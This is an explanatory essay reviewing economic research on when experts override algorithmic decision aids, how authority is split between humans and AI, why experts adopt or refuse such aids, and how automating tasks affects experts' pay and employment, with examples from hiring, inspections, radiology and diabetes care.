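An organisation that gives its experts a decision aid has to decide whether they can override it. Most let them. This works well if experts override the aid because they have information it lacks, and badly if they do so out of prejudice or misplaced confidence. The organisation usually knows that an expert overrode the aid, but not why they did.

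### Recruiters who overrule a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used records that many firms already keep to tell the two reasons apart. They studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An outside company supplied an online test of skills, personality and reasoning, which rated 48 per cent of applicants green, 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

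The researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive, because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half of those who left were gone within 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer, so the test provided useful information.

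A recruiter makes an "exception" by hiring a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. To allow for differences between groups of applicants, the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs. A recruiter who hires three greens and one yellow has passed over two greens for that yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made the maximum of 4 × 5 = 20 exceptions, so the exception rate is 10 per cent. The average rate in the study was 22 per cent.

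In the researchers' model, a recruiter tries to maximise

(1 − k) × the worker's value to the firm + k × something irrelevant to the firm

The irrelevant part could be a shared hobby or a misleading first impression. A recruiter with k = 0 picks a yellow over a green only when they learn something in the interview good enough to outweigh the rating, so their exceptions improve the average hire. A higher k leads to more exceptions, but the extra ones make the average hire worse. If recruiters who make many exceptions get worse results, private information cannot be the only reason for their exceptions.

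Recruiters who made more exceptions got worse results. Among recruiters at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 per cent shorter job stays among the people hired. The test also helped less at sites where exceptions were common. The estimates imply that it lengthened stays by about 45 per cent at a site one standard deviation below the average exception rate, and by 9 per cent at a site one standard deviation above it.

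The firms' records did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where green applicants turned the job down. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows about 12 per cent longer. This check may favour the test, since recruiters may have gone back only for the best of those they had passed over. Recruiters do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, because output per hour was no higher among the hires of recruiters who made more exceptions, though that measure was available for only a quarter of hires.

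The results suggest that the recruiters who override the aid most often should do so less. They do not show that a firm should forbid exceptions, because every recruiter in the study could make them, and the study compares those who made more with those who made fewer. A cap on exceptions might work better than a ban. Recruiters' private information may also be more valuable in complex jobs, or where the person hiring will supervise the new worker.

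Restaurant inspectors also overrode good predictions. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department. The city was Boston, according to an early draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019). Inspectors received lists of restaurants that combined their own top choices with those of two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp.

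According to a later draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), the algorithms' choices had over 50 per cent more violations than the inspectors' own, and the simple average did almost as well as the machine-learning model. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices, and there was little sign that this saved travel time or helped them catch more serious violations. They were probably not objecting to software itself, because the department had not told them that algorithms produced the recommendations. The 50 per cent figure may be too high, since violations are recorded only where inspectors go, and they may have visited the worst of the algorithms' choices. The researchers concluded that such selection could not explain the whole difference.

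### Authority and the effort to find things out

These results favour limiting experts' discretion, but experts with less say also have less reason to investigate a case. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this trade-off in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An expert and an AI each try to discover what the available options are worth. The AI succeeds with probability E and identifies the option best for the firm. The expert succeeds with probability e, which depends on effort, and identifies the option the expert likes best. Whichever has authority follows its own finding if it has one and otherwise accepts the other's. If both fail, nothing happens.

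Suppose the firm gets 100 from its own favourite option and 90 from the expert's. The expert gets half as much satisfaction from the firm's favourite as from their own. Effort becomes steadily more tiring, and an expert with no AI would choose to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The model then gives

e = 0.8 × (1 − E/2) if the expert has authority

e = 0.8 × (1 − E) if the AI has authority

An expert with authority gains something from effort even when the AI succeeds, because they can choose their own favourite instead. If the AI has authority, the expert's effort matters only when the AI fails. The firm's average payoffs are:

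| How often the AI succeeds | Expert's success rate with authority | Firm's payoff, expert has authority | Expert's success rate without authority | Firm's payoff, AI has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 80% | 72 | – | – |
| 25% | 70% | 70.5 | 60% | 65.5 |
| 50% | 60% | 74 | 40% | 68 |
| 75% | 50% | 82.5 | 20% | 79.5 |
| 95% | 42% | 92.9 | 4% | 95.2 |

An AI that succeeds a quarter of the time makes the firm worse off than having no AI, whoever decides, because the firm loses more from the drop in the expert's effort than it gains from the AI. If the expert decides, the AI must succeed more than 40 per cent of the time for the firm to benefit. The AI should have authority only if it succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time, even though its choices are always better for the firm than the expert's.

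The firm may also want an AI whose suggestions the expert dislikes. Suppose the AI still succeeds half the time but now suggests an option worth 90 to the firm and nothing to the expert. An expert with authority again works hard enough to succeed 80 per cent of the time, to avoid having to accept the AI's choice, and the firm's payoff rises from 74 to 81. Athey and colleagues call this an "antagonistic" AI.

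How far this applies depends on how strongly real experts respond. The fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o put in less effort when it was confident, but this mostly did little harm. In the theoretical model, the firm also cannot pay for effort directly.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that paying experts for correct results becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose checking the AI's answer costs an expert $1 worth of effort and catches half of its errors. If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 10 percentage points, so the bonus for a correct result must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the bonus must be at least $100. An expert may therefore accept the AI's answer just to avoid unrewarded work, even when they could do better. *When Thinking Pays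 Off* (2025) proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions instead.

### Assigning cases at a Peruvian agency

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in Peru that took the assignment of cases away from managers altogether. The researchers worked with the national environmental enforcement agency, whose legal analysts prepare cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. Cases expire if the agency misses the legal deadlines. Managers had always chosen which analyst got which case, and in 2023 the agency built an algorithm to do it instead.

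The algorithm randomly divided the cases evenly among the analysts in each economic sector, then calculated which ones each analyst had time for. It repeated this a hundred times, and the agency used the version that was projected to complete the most cases by the end of the year. The algorithm also suggested a completion date for each stage of a case.

The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. A random draw gave 56 analysts the algorithm's lists, while managers assigned cases to the other 39. The researchers separately randomised which cases displayed the suggested dates. Analysts finished about 40 per cent of all cases by the end of 2023. Replacing the managers lowered this share by 5 percentage points, and displaying dates raised it by about 4. Neither intervention had a detectable effect on fines or appeals.

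Both effects are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only after adjustment for case and analyst characteristics. The agency also cancelled 7 of the 46 lists in the managers' group before the study began, but only 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's, which could have made the groups less comparable.

The experiment in Peru is informative because where managers lost their authority was random and did not depend on their behaviour. The hiring study, by contrast, had to infer the value of discretion from differences between recruiters. In Peru, both groups' cases also came from the same pool, and the same system both replaced a human decision and gave advice that people could ignore.

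The two treatments differ in more than who had the final say, however. The algorithm removed the managers' judgement and also evened out workloads. The dates went to analysts, not managers, and concerned when to do the work rather than who should do it. No managers received the algorithm's list with permission to change it, which would have been the fairest test of a decision aid against automation.

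Managers seem to have used what they knew about their staff. In the managers' group, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to be handling a complex case, compared with 3 points in the algorithm's group. The algorithm's disadvantage was almost entirely in complex cases. But the evidence that matching experienced analysts to complex cases caused the difference is weak, because experienced analysts finished no more cases on time than others after adjustment for complexity and workload. Managers may also have chosen unusually well because the experiment left them fewer analysts to consider.

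The dates may only have changed the order in which analysts worked on their cases. An analyst who sees dates on a third of the cases may do those first and neglect the rest. Analysts with the algorithm's lists were randomly given dates on either all or half of their cases, and those with more dates did not finish noticeably more cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León report that dates helped mainly when managers assigned the cases, but the estimate of how much a date's effect differed between the groups is too uncertain to confirm this.

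### Who should want a decision aid

An aid can improve decisions only if experts use it. Suppose experts adopt an aid only when the gain in accuracy justifies the effort of learning and running it. In the hypothetical example at the start, the aid raised a weak expert's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent and a strong expert's from 80 to 85. If both consider the effort worthwhile only for a gain of more than 10 percentage points, only the weak expert should adopt the aid. Both would then be 80 per cent accurate, whereas a gap of 5 points would remain if both used it.

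Now suppose another aid complements skill, raising the weak expert from 60 to 65 and the strong one from 80 to 92. Only the strong expert should adopt it, which widens the gap from 20 points to 32, compared with 27 if both used it. So when experts judge their own gains correctly, voluntary adoption makes substitutes for skill narrow the gap more, and complements widen it more, than if everyone used the aid.

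Experts do not know their gains, though, and act on what they believe:

adopt if (expected accuracy with the aid − believed accuracy without it) > trouble

If the weak expert in the first example believes they are right 75 per cent of the time, they expect the aid to add 5 points instead of the 20 they would actually gain, and they refuse it even though it would have helped them a great deal. The strong expert also refuses it, with good reason, because their gain really would be only 5 points.

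### Knowing how good you are

Weak performers often misjudge themselves. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers measured each person's ability on the other half, which reduces the distortion from lucky or unlucky scores evening out.

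Without the AI, people were right 65.5 per cent of the time, and about four-fifths were overconfident. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Seeing the AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but 68 per cent of those who saw them still did worse than they would have by copying the AI every time.

People of lower ability gained more from the AI, so it was a substitute for skill. Among people of equal ability, those with better self-knowledge, meaning that their confidence was closer to their accuracy, gained more. People one standard deviation below average in ability and one above average in self-knowledge gained nearly 10 points, while the estimates imply a gain of less than 3 points for people with high ability and poor self-knowledge. Overconfident people lost most where the AI was right, presumably because they did not follow it, and underconfident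 people lost most where it was wrong.

How well people know their own accuracy affects how much an aid narrows the gap between them. The gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without the AI and 3.9 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would have shrunk to 2.3 if everybody had known their own accuracy, because less able people tended to have less realistic confidence. That estimate comes from a statistical model, and the researchers did not train anyone to judge themselves better. They also did not study adoption, because participants could ignore the AI's estimate but did not choose whether to receive it.

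Radiologists show a weaker version of the same pattern. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the chest X-ray experiment using all 227 radiologists and 15 conditions. Across these, the radiologists' agreement with the specialists rose slightly with the algorithm, from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent. Based on unaided accuracy alone, less accurate radiologists did not clearly gain more (p = 0.052). But among radiologists whose confidence was equally realistic, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.7 percentage points more. Realistic confidence also helped, as radiologists one standard deviation higher on this measure gained 0.5 points more than equally accurate colleagues.

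These are associations, and some weaken when Martin changes the method. For instance, neither is statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. The associations suggest that the algorithm was a mild substitute for skill, which the earlier analysis of unaided accuracy had not shown.

### Other reasons to refuse a useful aid

People may also give up on an aid after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who made the same mistake.

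This is a serious obstacle for a new tool, because an imperfect aid is likely to make a mistake early on. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of making at least one error in its first 20 cases. An expert who abandons it after that error may return to their own judgement, which could be wrong twice as often.

Distrust may be strongest among the people with the most to gain. *Calibration Making AI a Partner at Work*, from the American think tank AEI, cites a 2024 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which lower-income and less-educated workers were more sceptical of AI. They feared losing their jobs and having no control over how AI affected them. Better evidence that a tool works would not remove these fears, because they are not about its accuracy.

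Experts can also refuse an aid because its benefits go to somebody else. If a consultant charges $100 an hour and spends an hour on each case, an aid that saves 12 minutes reduces the fee per case to $80. If the consultant charged $100 per case instead, the same aid would raise earnings to $125 an hour, provided there were enough cases to fill the time. Similarly, a doctor paid for each test has little reason to welcome software that identifies unnecessary ones, even if it would spare patients expense and risk.

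An aid that substitutes for skill particularly threatens the best experts, who gain little accuracy from it and may lose the advantage that justified their pay or reputation. Colleagues often consult these same experts about new tools. Experts may also lose authority. In the economic model of *Strategic automation and decision making authority*, greater access to automation leads firms to centralise more of their decisions.

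Liability can discourage doctors from using an aid or encourage them to use it. If a doctor overrides a warning, a patient's lawyer can use the record of it, and the doctor can avoid creating that record by never turning the software on. But once most hospitals use an aid, a doctor who did not use it may have to explain why. Fear of blame may also have pulled the bail judges in both directions.

Recent medical trials show that having access to an aid, opening it and acting on it are separate steps. Some physicians in the Pakistani and American trials never opened their chatbot. The Kenyan clinical officers received advice without asking for it, but they often did not follow it. Doctors in ordinary practice may behave differently from those in trials.

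Letting experts keep some control may make them more willing to use an aid. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An organisation may therefore gain from allowing changes even if they make the aid's forecasts less accurate on average. Suppose unaided experts are right 70 per cent of the time, the aid alone 82 per cent, and the aid with experts' small changes 80 per cent. If half the experts use an aid they cannot alter, overall accuracy is 76 per cent. If 80 per cent use it because they can alter its forecasts, overall accuracy is 78 per cent.

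An employer can also require experts to consult the aid but let them override it, as the Medicare exchange did after most of its advisers had ignored the optional version. Overconfident and distrustful experts then see output they would not have looked for, but they may still give it too little weight. The Boston inspectors, for example, had the algorithms' choices on their lists but mostly inspected other places.

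## Pay and numbers of experts after some of their tasks are automated

An aid that experts use every day takes over part of their work. Their pay then depends on how valuable the remaining work is and how many other people could do it. In 1980, American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine record-keeping. Computers later took over that work, but the two occupations fared differently afterwards.

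| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the kind of work that remained. Computers took over the easy part of an accounting clerk's job, recording transactions, and left harder tasks that still need training, such as finding out why two sets of accounts disagree. Inventory clerks lost the hard part of their job, which was keeping records and working out prices. They now mostly count, weigh and stock goods, which nearly anyone can do.

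### Who can do the job that remains

In Autor and Thompson's model, expert tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 1. A person with expertise e can do every task up to e and none above it. Each occupation also includes generic tasks, which anybody can do but machines cannot, and its workers must do everything that machines don't. If machines can do all expert tasks up to level I, a person can enter an occupation whose hardest task has level φ when

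max(e, I) ≥ φ

Suppose workers' expertise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and machines can do tasks that require expertise of up to 0.3. A job whose hardest task requires 0.4 is open to 60 per cent of workers, and a job whose hardest task requires 0.8 is open to 20 per cent. Machines then improve and can do tasks that require up to 0.5. The easier job is left with only generic tasks, which anyone can do, so newcomers enter and push its pay down. The harder job still requires expertise of 0.8, but its workers leave more of the simple tasks to machines and produce more, so their pay rises.

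The harder job is still open to 20 per cent of workers, though, because automating its simple tasks disqualifies no one. In the model, its employment falls only relative to employment in the job that everybody can now enter. The pool of qualified workers shrinks only if the job also gains harder tasks, although Autor and Thompson often describe this kind of automation as shrinking the pool by itself. They acknowledge that accounting clerks might have become fewer for a simpler reason, because each clerk can do more and firms need a limited amount of bookkeeping. The model excludes this explanation by assuming that when the price of an occupation's output falls by 1 per cent, customers buy over 1 per cent more of it.

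Taxi driving seems to have lost its expert task, since navigation apps made knowledge of the streets less valuable. According to Autor and Thompson, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 40 per cent above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249 per cent above it in 2018, while their pay fell behind other workers'. Ride-hailing companies also recruited drivers without taxi licences in those years, so navigation apps do not explain all of the change.

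Automation's effect on pay and the number of workers can change direction within one occupation. In their essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of Amazon's warehouses. Software first took over the tracking and calculating, which made the work easier to enter. As robots take over the physical tasks, the remaining jobs could become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

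### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

To test the model on the whole labour market, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task requires. They reasoned that experts invent terms for things they encounter often and other people rarely do. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary reading and confined to a few subjects. "Elasticity" counts because it usually appears in writing about economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't count because it appears in writing about many subjects, including medicine and law. They adjusted the scores using a list of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know, because some everyday words, such as "mop", are rare in print but not technical.

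This method misjudges some jobs. Managers' work, for example, looks inexpert because descriptions of it use vague, common words such as "improve efficiency". Still, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. These figures are unadjusted, as the paper's own table shows, although the essay on AI presents them as adjusted for education and type of occupation. With both adjustments, the differences are about 7 and 12 per cent.

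The researchers then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, using a language model to match tasks that were the same but worded differently. They counted unmatched tasks from 1977 as removed and unmatched tasks from 2018 as added. The table gives the estimated relationship between each kind of change and pay and employment from 1980 to 2018, holding the other kind constant.

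| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 per cent | +3.3% | +14% |

Extra tasks raise both pay and employment, as greater demand for workers would. Requiring more expertise raises pay but lowers employment, as a smaller supply of qualified workers would. These are averages, and occupations vary widely around them. Changes in required expertise alone account for less than 4 per cent of the differences between occupations in pay growth and about 2 per cent of those in employment growth.

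Something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay, so Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. This prediction uses no later information. Pay rose in occupations where losing those tasks would have raised average expertise and fell where it would have lowered it, which is good evidence for the half of the theory about pay.

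The evidence on employment is weaker. Across 300 occupations, the prediction had no clear relationship with job growth. The expected relationship appeared only after the researchers dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators and the operators of office, textile and metal-cutting machines. They dropped these because, in their model, every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, and these jobs apparently kept very few. But those four occupations are especially relevant to the concern that AI will do most of a job.

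### Applying the clerks' history to AI

The same tool can raise pay for some members of a profession and lower it for others. Autor and Thompson expect coding software to take over routine debugging and boilerplate from senior programmers, who can then concentrate on design and earn more. Writing basic code is the most expert work many junior programmers do, so the same software should lower their pay. It should also open the field to people who know what they want to build but lack technical skill.

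Autor and Thompson suggest that software able to diagnose complex conditions could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners who take on some of the work. If the law allows only doctors to make the diagnosis, nurse practitioners cannot compete with them and push down their pay. Nurse practitioners using the software would also have to do roughly as well as doctors, which the trials of diagnostic aids have not tested.

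Their evidence, which they call illustrative, comes from computers that followed explicit rules. AI learns from examples, so it can acquire skills that nobody has written down, including some that the model treats as permanently human. The model also assumes that machines move steadily from less expert tasks to more expert ones. A language model that can suggest a diagnosis but cannot examine a patient doesn't follow that order.

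### A worker with more time for fewer tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers jobs in which a worker's time is limited and output is the quality of each task multiplied together. For example, a lawyer's excellent argument is worth little if it is filed after the deadline. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a disaster the economist Michael Kremer had used to illustrate production in which one bad step can ruin everything.

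Suppose a worker divides the day equally between two tasks and does each at a quality of 0.5. Output is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine then takes over one task and also does it at 0.5. The worker can now spend the whole day on the other task and do it at a quality of 1, so output doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Even a machine that did its task at 0.3 would raise output from 0.25 to 0.3.

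Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, set out the general case. If machines do k of a job's n tasks at quality θ, and the worker divides h hours equally among the rest, then

output = θᵏ × (h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

when an hour's work adds 1 to a task's quality. Automation lowers the first factor if the machines are imperfect, but it gives the worker more time for each remaining task. The formula covers only jobs in which the worker still has something to do. If machines do everything, output is θⁿ, and the worker's extra time has no use.

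The two-task example shows what this means for pay. If a machine can do only one of the tasks, the employer can produce nothing without the worker, whose contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Now suppose that equally good machines become available for both tasks and cost nothing:

| Quality of the machines | Output with the worker doing one task | Output with machines doing both | What the worker adds |
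|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The employer will pay no more than the worker adds. In this example, the worker never adds more than the original 0.25, and that amount falls to zero as the machines approach perfection, although output keeps rising. The worker's pay therefore rises only if the machines cannot do one of the tasks. Gans argues more cautiously in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation is a credible threat, the worker may be more productive than ever, but the employer also has a better alternative. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, reaches a similar conclusion for whole economies, where partial automation raises demand for the remaining human work and full automation lowers it. Chess went through both stages, with teams of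 people and computers briefly outplaying computers alone until human help no longer improved the computers' play.

Employers also have more reason to automate the last remaining task in a job than one task out of twenty, because only automating the last one saves a whole salary. Imas and a co-author therefore worry more about lorry drivers than about management consultants, even though language models can do more of a consultant's tasks. Gans and Goldfarb argue that common measures of "exposure" to AI, which count the share of tasks it could help with, overstate job losses where tasks depend on one another.

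Higher output per worker does not guarantee more jobs, since demand for the work may not grow as fast. Workers also do not always use the time an aid saves to do the rest of the job better. The Colorado social workers discussed each report for as long as before and seem to have made better choices, which fits the theory, but the Medicare advisers mostly finished their calls sooner.

The two theories disagree about what happens to pay when an aid takes over the most expert part of a job. Autor and Thompson expect pay to fall because more people can do the remaining work. In Gans and Goldfarb's theory, all workers have the same ability, so nobody new becomes qualified, and pay can rise whichever task the machine takes over. For doctors, the effect on pay depends on whether many other people could do the work left after diagnosis, and whether the law would let them.

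Employers can also change which tasks each job includes. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) imagines a hospital whose software reads images. The hospital could ask radiologists to advise other doctors and also oversee the software, or it could give the oversight to a separate specialist. Combining the tasks rewards people who are good at several things, while separating them rewards those who excel at one. Gans shows that such changes can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task.

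### Experts who solve other people's hard cases

Many organisations already send ordinary cases to junior staff, who pass on the ones they can't solve. Autor and Thompson compare their theory with Ide and Talamàs's (2024) models of such organisations, in which the same technology can raise pay for more knowledgeable people and lower it for less knowledgeable ones. The effect on pay depends largely on whether the AI can work autonomously or only advise.

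Suppose each junior passes 3 of 10 daily problems to an expert who can solve 30 a day. One expert can then support 10 juniors. If an AI that only gives advice helps the juniors solve 2 of those 3 problems, one expert can support 30 juniors. The juniors are more productive, but employers need fewer experts unless they employ three times as many juniors.

An autonomous AI with a junior's knowledge would have the opposite effect. It would compete with juniors for jobs but still pass 3 in every 10 problems to experts. If such AI is cheap, employers will use a lot of it, and experts who can solve the hard cases will be in great demand. That demand would shrink as the AI learned to solve those cases too. Most decision aids in hospitals and courts only advise, while selective automation lets software finish the easy cases by itself. The same prediction software could therefore help junior staff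 in one organisation and replace them in another.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, reports that demand for radiologists has risen instead. The American College of Radiology calls the persistent shortage a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

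Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology than about jobs. Software can outperform most radiologists at spotting certain conditions, as the chest X-ray experiment showed. His mistake was to predict the number of jobs from the software's accuracy alone.

One explanation for the shortage is that an ageing population needs more scans. If reading images takes half of a radiologist's time and software halves that time, the software saves a quarter of the working day. A one-third increase in scans would use up that saving. Training a radiologist also takes years, so supply cannot quickly catch up with demand.

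Another possibility is that the software has not saved much time. In the X-ray experiment, it made radiologists slightly slower. In the Swedish mammography trial, it cut readings by 44 per cent, but mainly by removing the second radiologist's reading, which most American screening centres never had.

Besides reading images, radiologists compare findings with the patient's history, decide how urgent a case is, tell other doctors about it and sign the report. The signature matters legally as well as medically, because liability rules assume that a person is responsible. A hospital might therefore keep a radiologist on cases that the software could handle alone.

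These explanations fit the past decade about equally well but lead to different predictions. If growth in scanning has protected radiologists, better software will reduce their numbers once that growth slows. If their other tasks have protected them, those who are good at advising colleagues should do well even when software reads every image. If the law has protected them, a change in the rules could remove many jobs at once.

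The shortage does not show which of the two theories is right either. Reading images is one of a radiologist's most expert tasks, so Autor and Thompson's model predicts easier entry and lower pay once software takes it over. That has not happened, but the model's condition has not been met, because radiologists still have to be able to read the images. Gans and Goldfarb's account, in which radiologists have more time for difficult cases, explains the shortage more easily, but an ageing population could also explain it without any effect from AI.

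### More specialist visits after automated insulin delivery

A study of diabetes shows how automation could create work for experts. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin because their bodies make little or none. An automated delivery system measures their blood sugar and adjusts the dose from a pump, but they still have to manage mealtime doses. In *Complements or Substitutes?*, Rashidi, Ugolini and Fiorentini (2026) followed 1,608 patients at four public clinics in Italy, 283 of whom adopted such a system.

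In the six months before adoption, 55 per cent of adopters saw a diabetes specialist. The estimated chance of a visit was 16 percentage points higher six months after adoption and 39 points higher after two years. Evidence for an increase in blood tests was weaker.

In the researchers' model, demand for clinicians' time is the number of tasks that need a clinician, multiplied by total spending on controlling the disease and divided by the cost of clinicians' time. Suppose 10 tasks need a clinician, and the device takes over 4 but creates 2 new ones, such as interpreting its records and solving technical problems. Clinicians now have 8 tasks, which would reduce demand for their time by 20 per cent. But if better technology leads doctors to aim for tighter control and total spending rises by half, demand rises by 20 per cent overall, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

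The size of the increase is doubtful. Doctors chose which patients got the device, often those whose blood sugar was hard to control, and these patients' visits were already following a different trend from those of similar patients before adoption. Rashidi and colleagues assumed that the earlier trend would have continued, and measured the effect as the departure from it. If they misjudged the trend by 5 percentage points per half-year, the estimate would be off by about 20 points after two years. They acknowledge that their estimates depend on this assumption.

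Extra visits may also reflect Italian rules rather than medical need, since the prescribing doctor remains responsible for monitoring the device and patients pay little or nothing for routine care. Other researchers have found that adopters need less emergency and hospital care, so more work for diabetes specialists may mean less for other doctors. The device also mainly replaces patients' daily decisions, and an aid that replaced specialists' decisions could easily reduce specialists' work instead.

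Studies of other devices for patients give mixed results. Rashidi and colleagues cite a home diagnostic device that raised the use of primary care by 12 per cent but reduced that of more intensive care, without increasing total spending. Patients who started using continuous blood-sugar monitors made fewer clinic visits and more telephone calls.

### Jobs in exposed professions

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Chicago Booth Review concludes that AI is already changing work but has not eliminated whole occupations. Both could be right, since an occupation can survive while employers stop hiring beginners.

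Newer evidence supports Autor and Thompson on pay but not on employment. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study in which Klein Teeselink and Carey examined hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Automation that lowered the expertise a job required was associated with stagnant wages, as the theory predicts. But it was also associated with job losses, whereas Autor and Thompson found job growth. With only 39 countries, the study has limited power to detect effects. Timing could also explain the difference, because an employer can stop hiring within months, while newcomers may take years to move into an occupation that has become easier to enter. Autor and Thompson measured changes over almost four decades.

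In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that employment of workers in their early twenties had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The change was mainly in the number of jobs, not in pay, whereas Autor and Thompson expect junior programmers to become lower paid and more numerous.

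Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used Danish records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in exposed occupations. The American decline also began when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for shocks that affect a whole firm, but a firm that needs to save money may cut its recruitment of beginners first, with or without AI. Both studies use data from before 2026, so neither measures the effect of the latest AI agents.

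Payroll records can also fail to show changes in the work itself. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who spends less time on documentation and more on building tools, while working the same hours for the same pay. Steady employment is therefore weak evidence that AI has not changed a profession.

If employers do hire fewer beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced staff, even if the tools don't weaken anyone's skills. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, medical residencies and similar schemes to fill the gap if experts remain valuable enough. But training is expensive, and an employer that pays for it may lose the trainee to a competitor. Each firm can therefore have reason to leave the training to others, even when they all need the experts.
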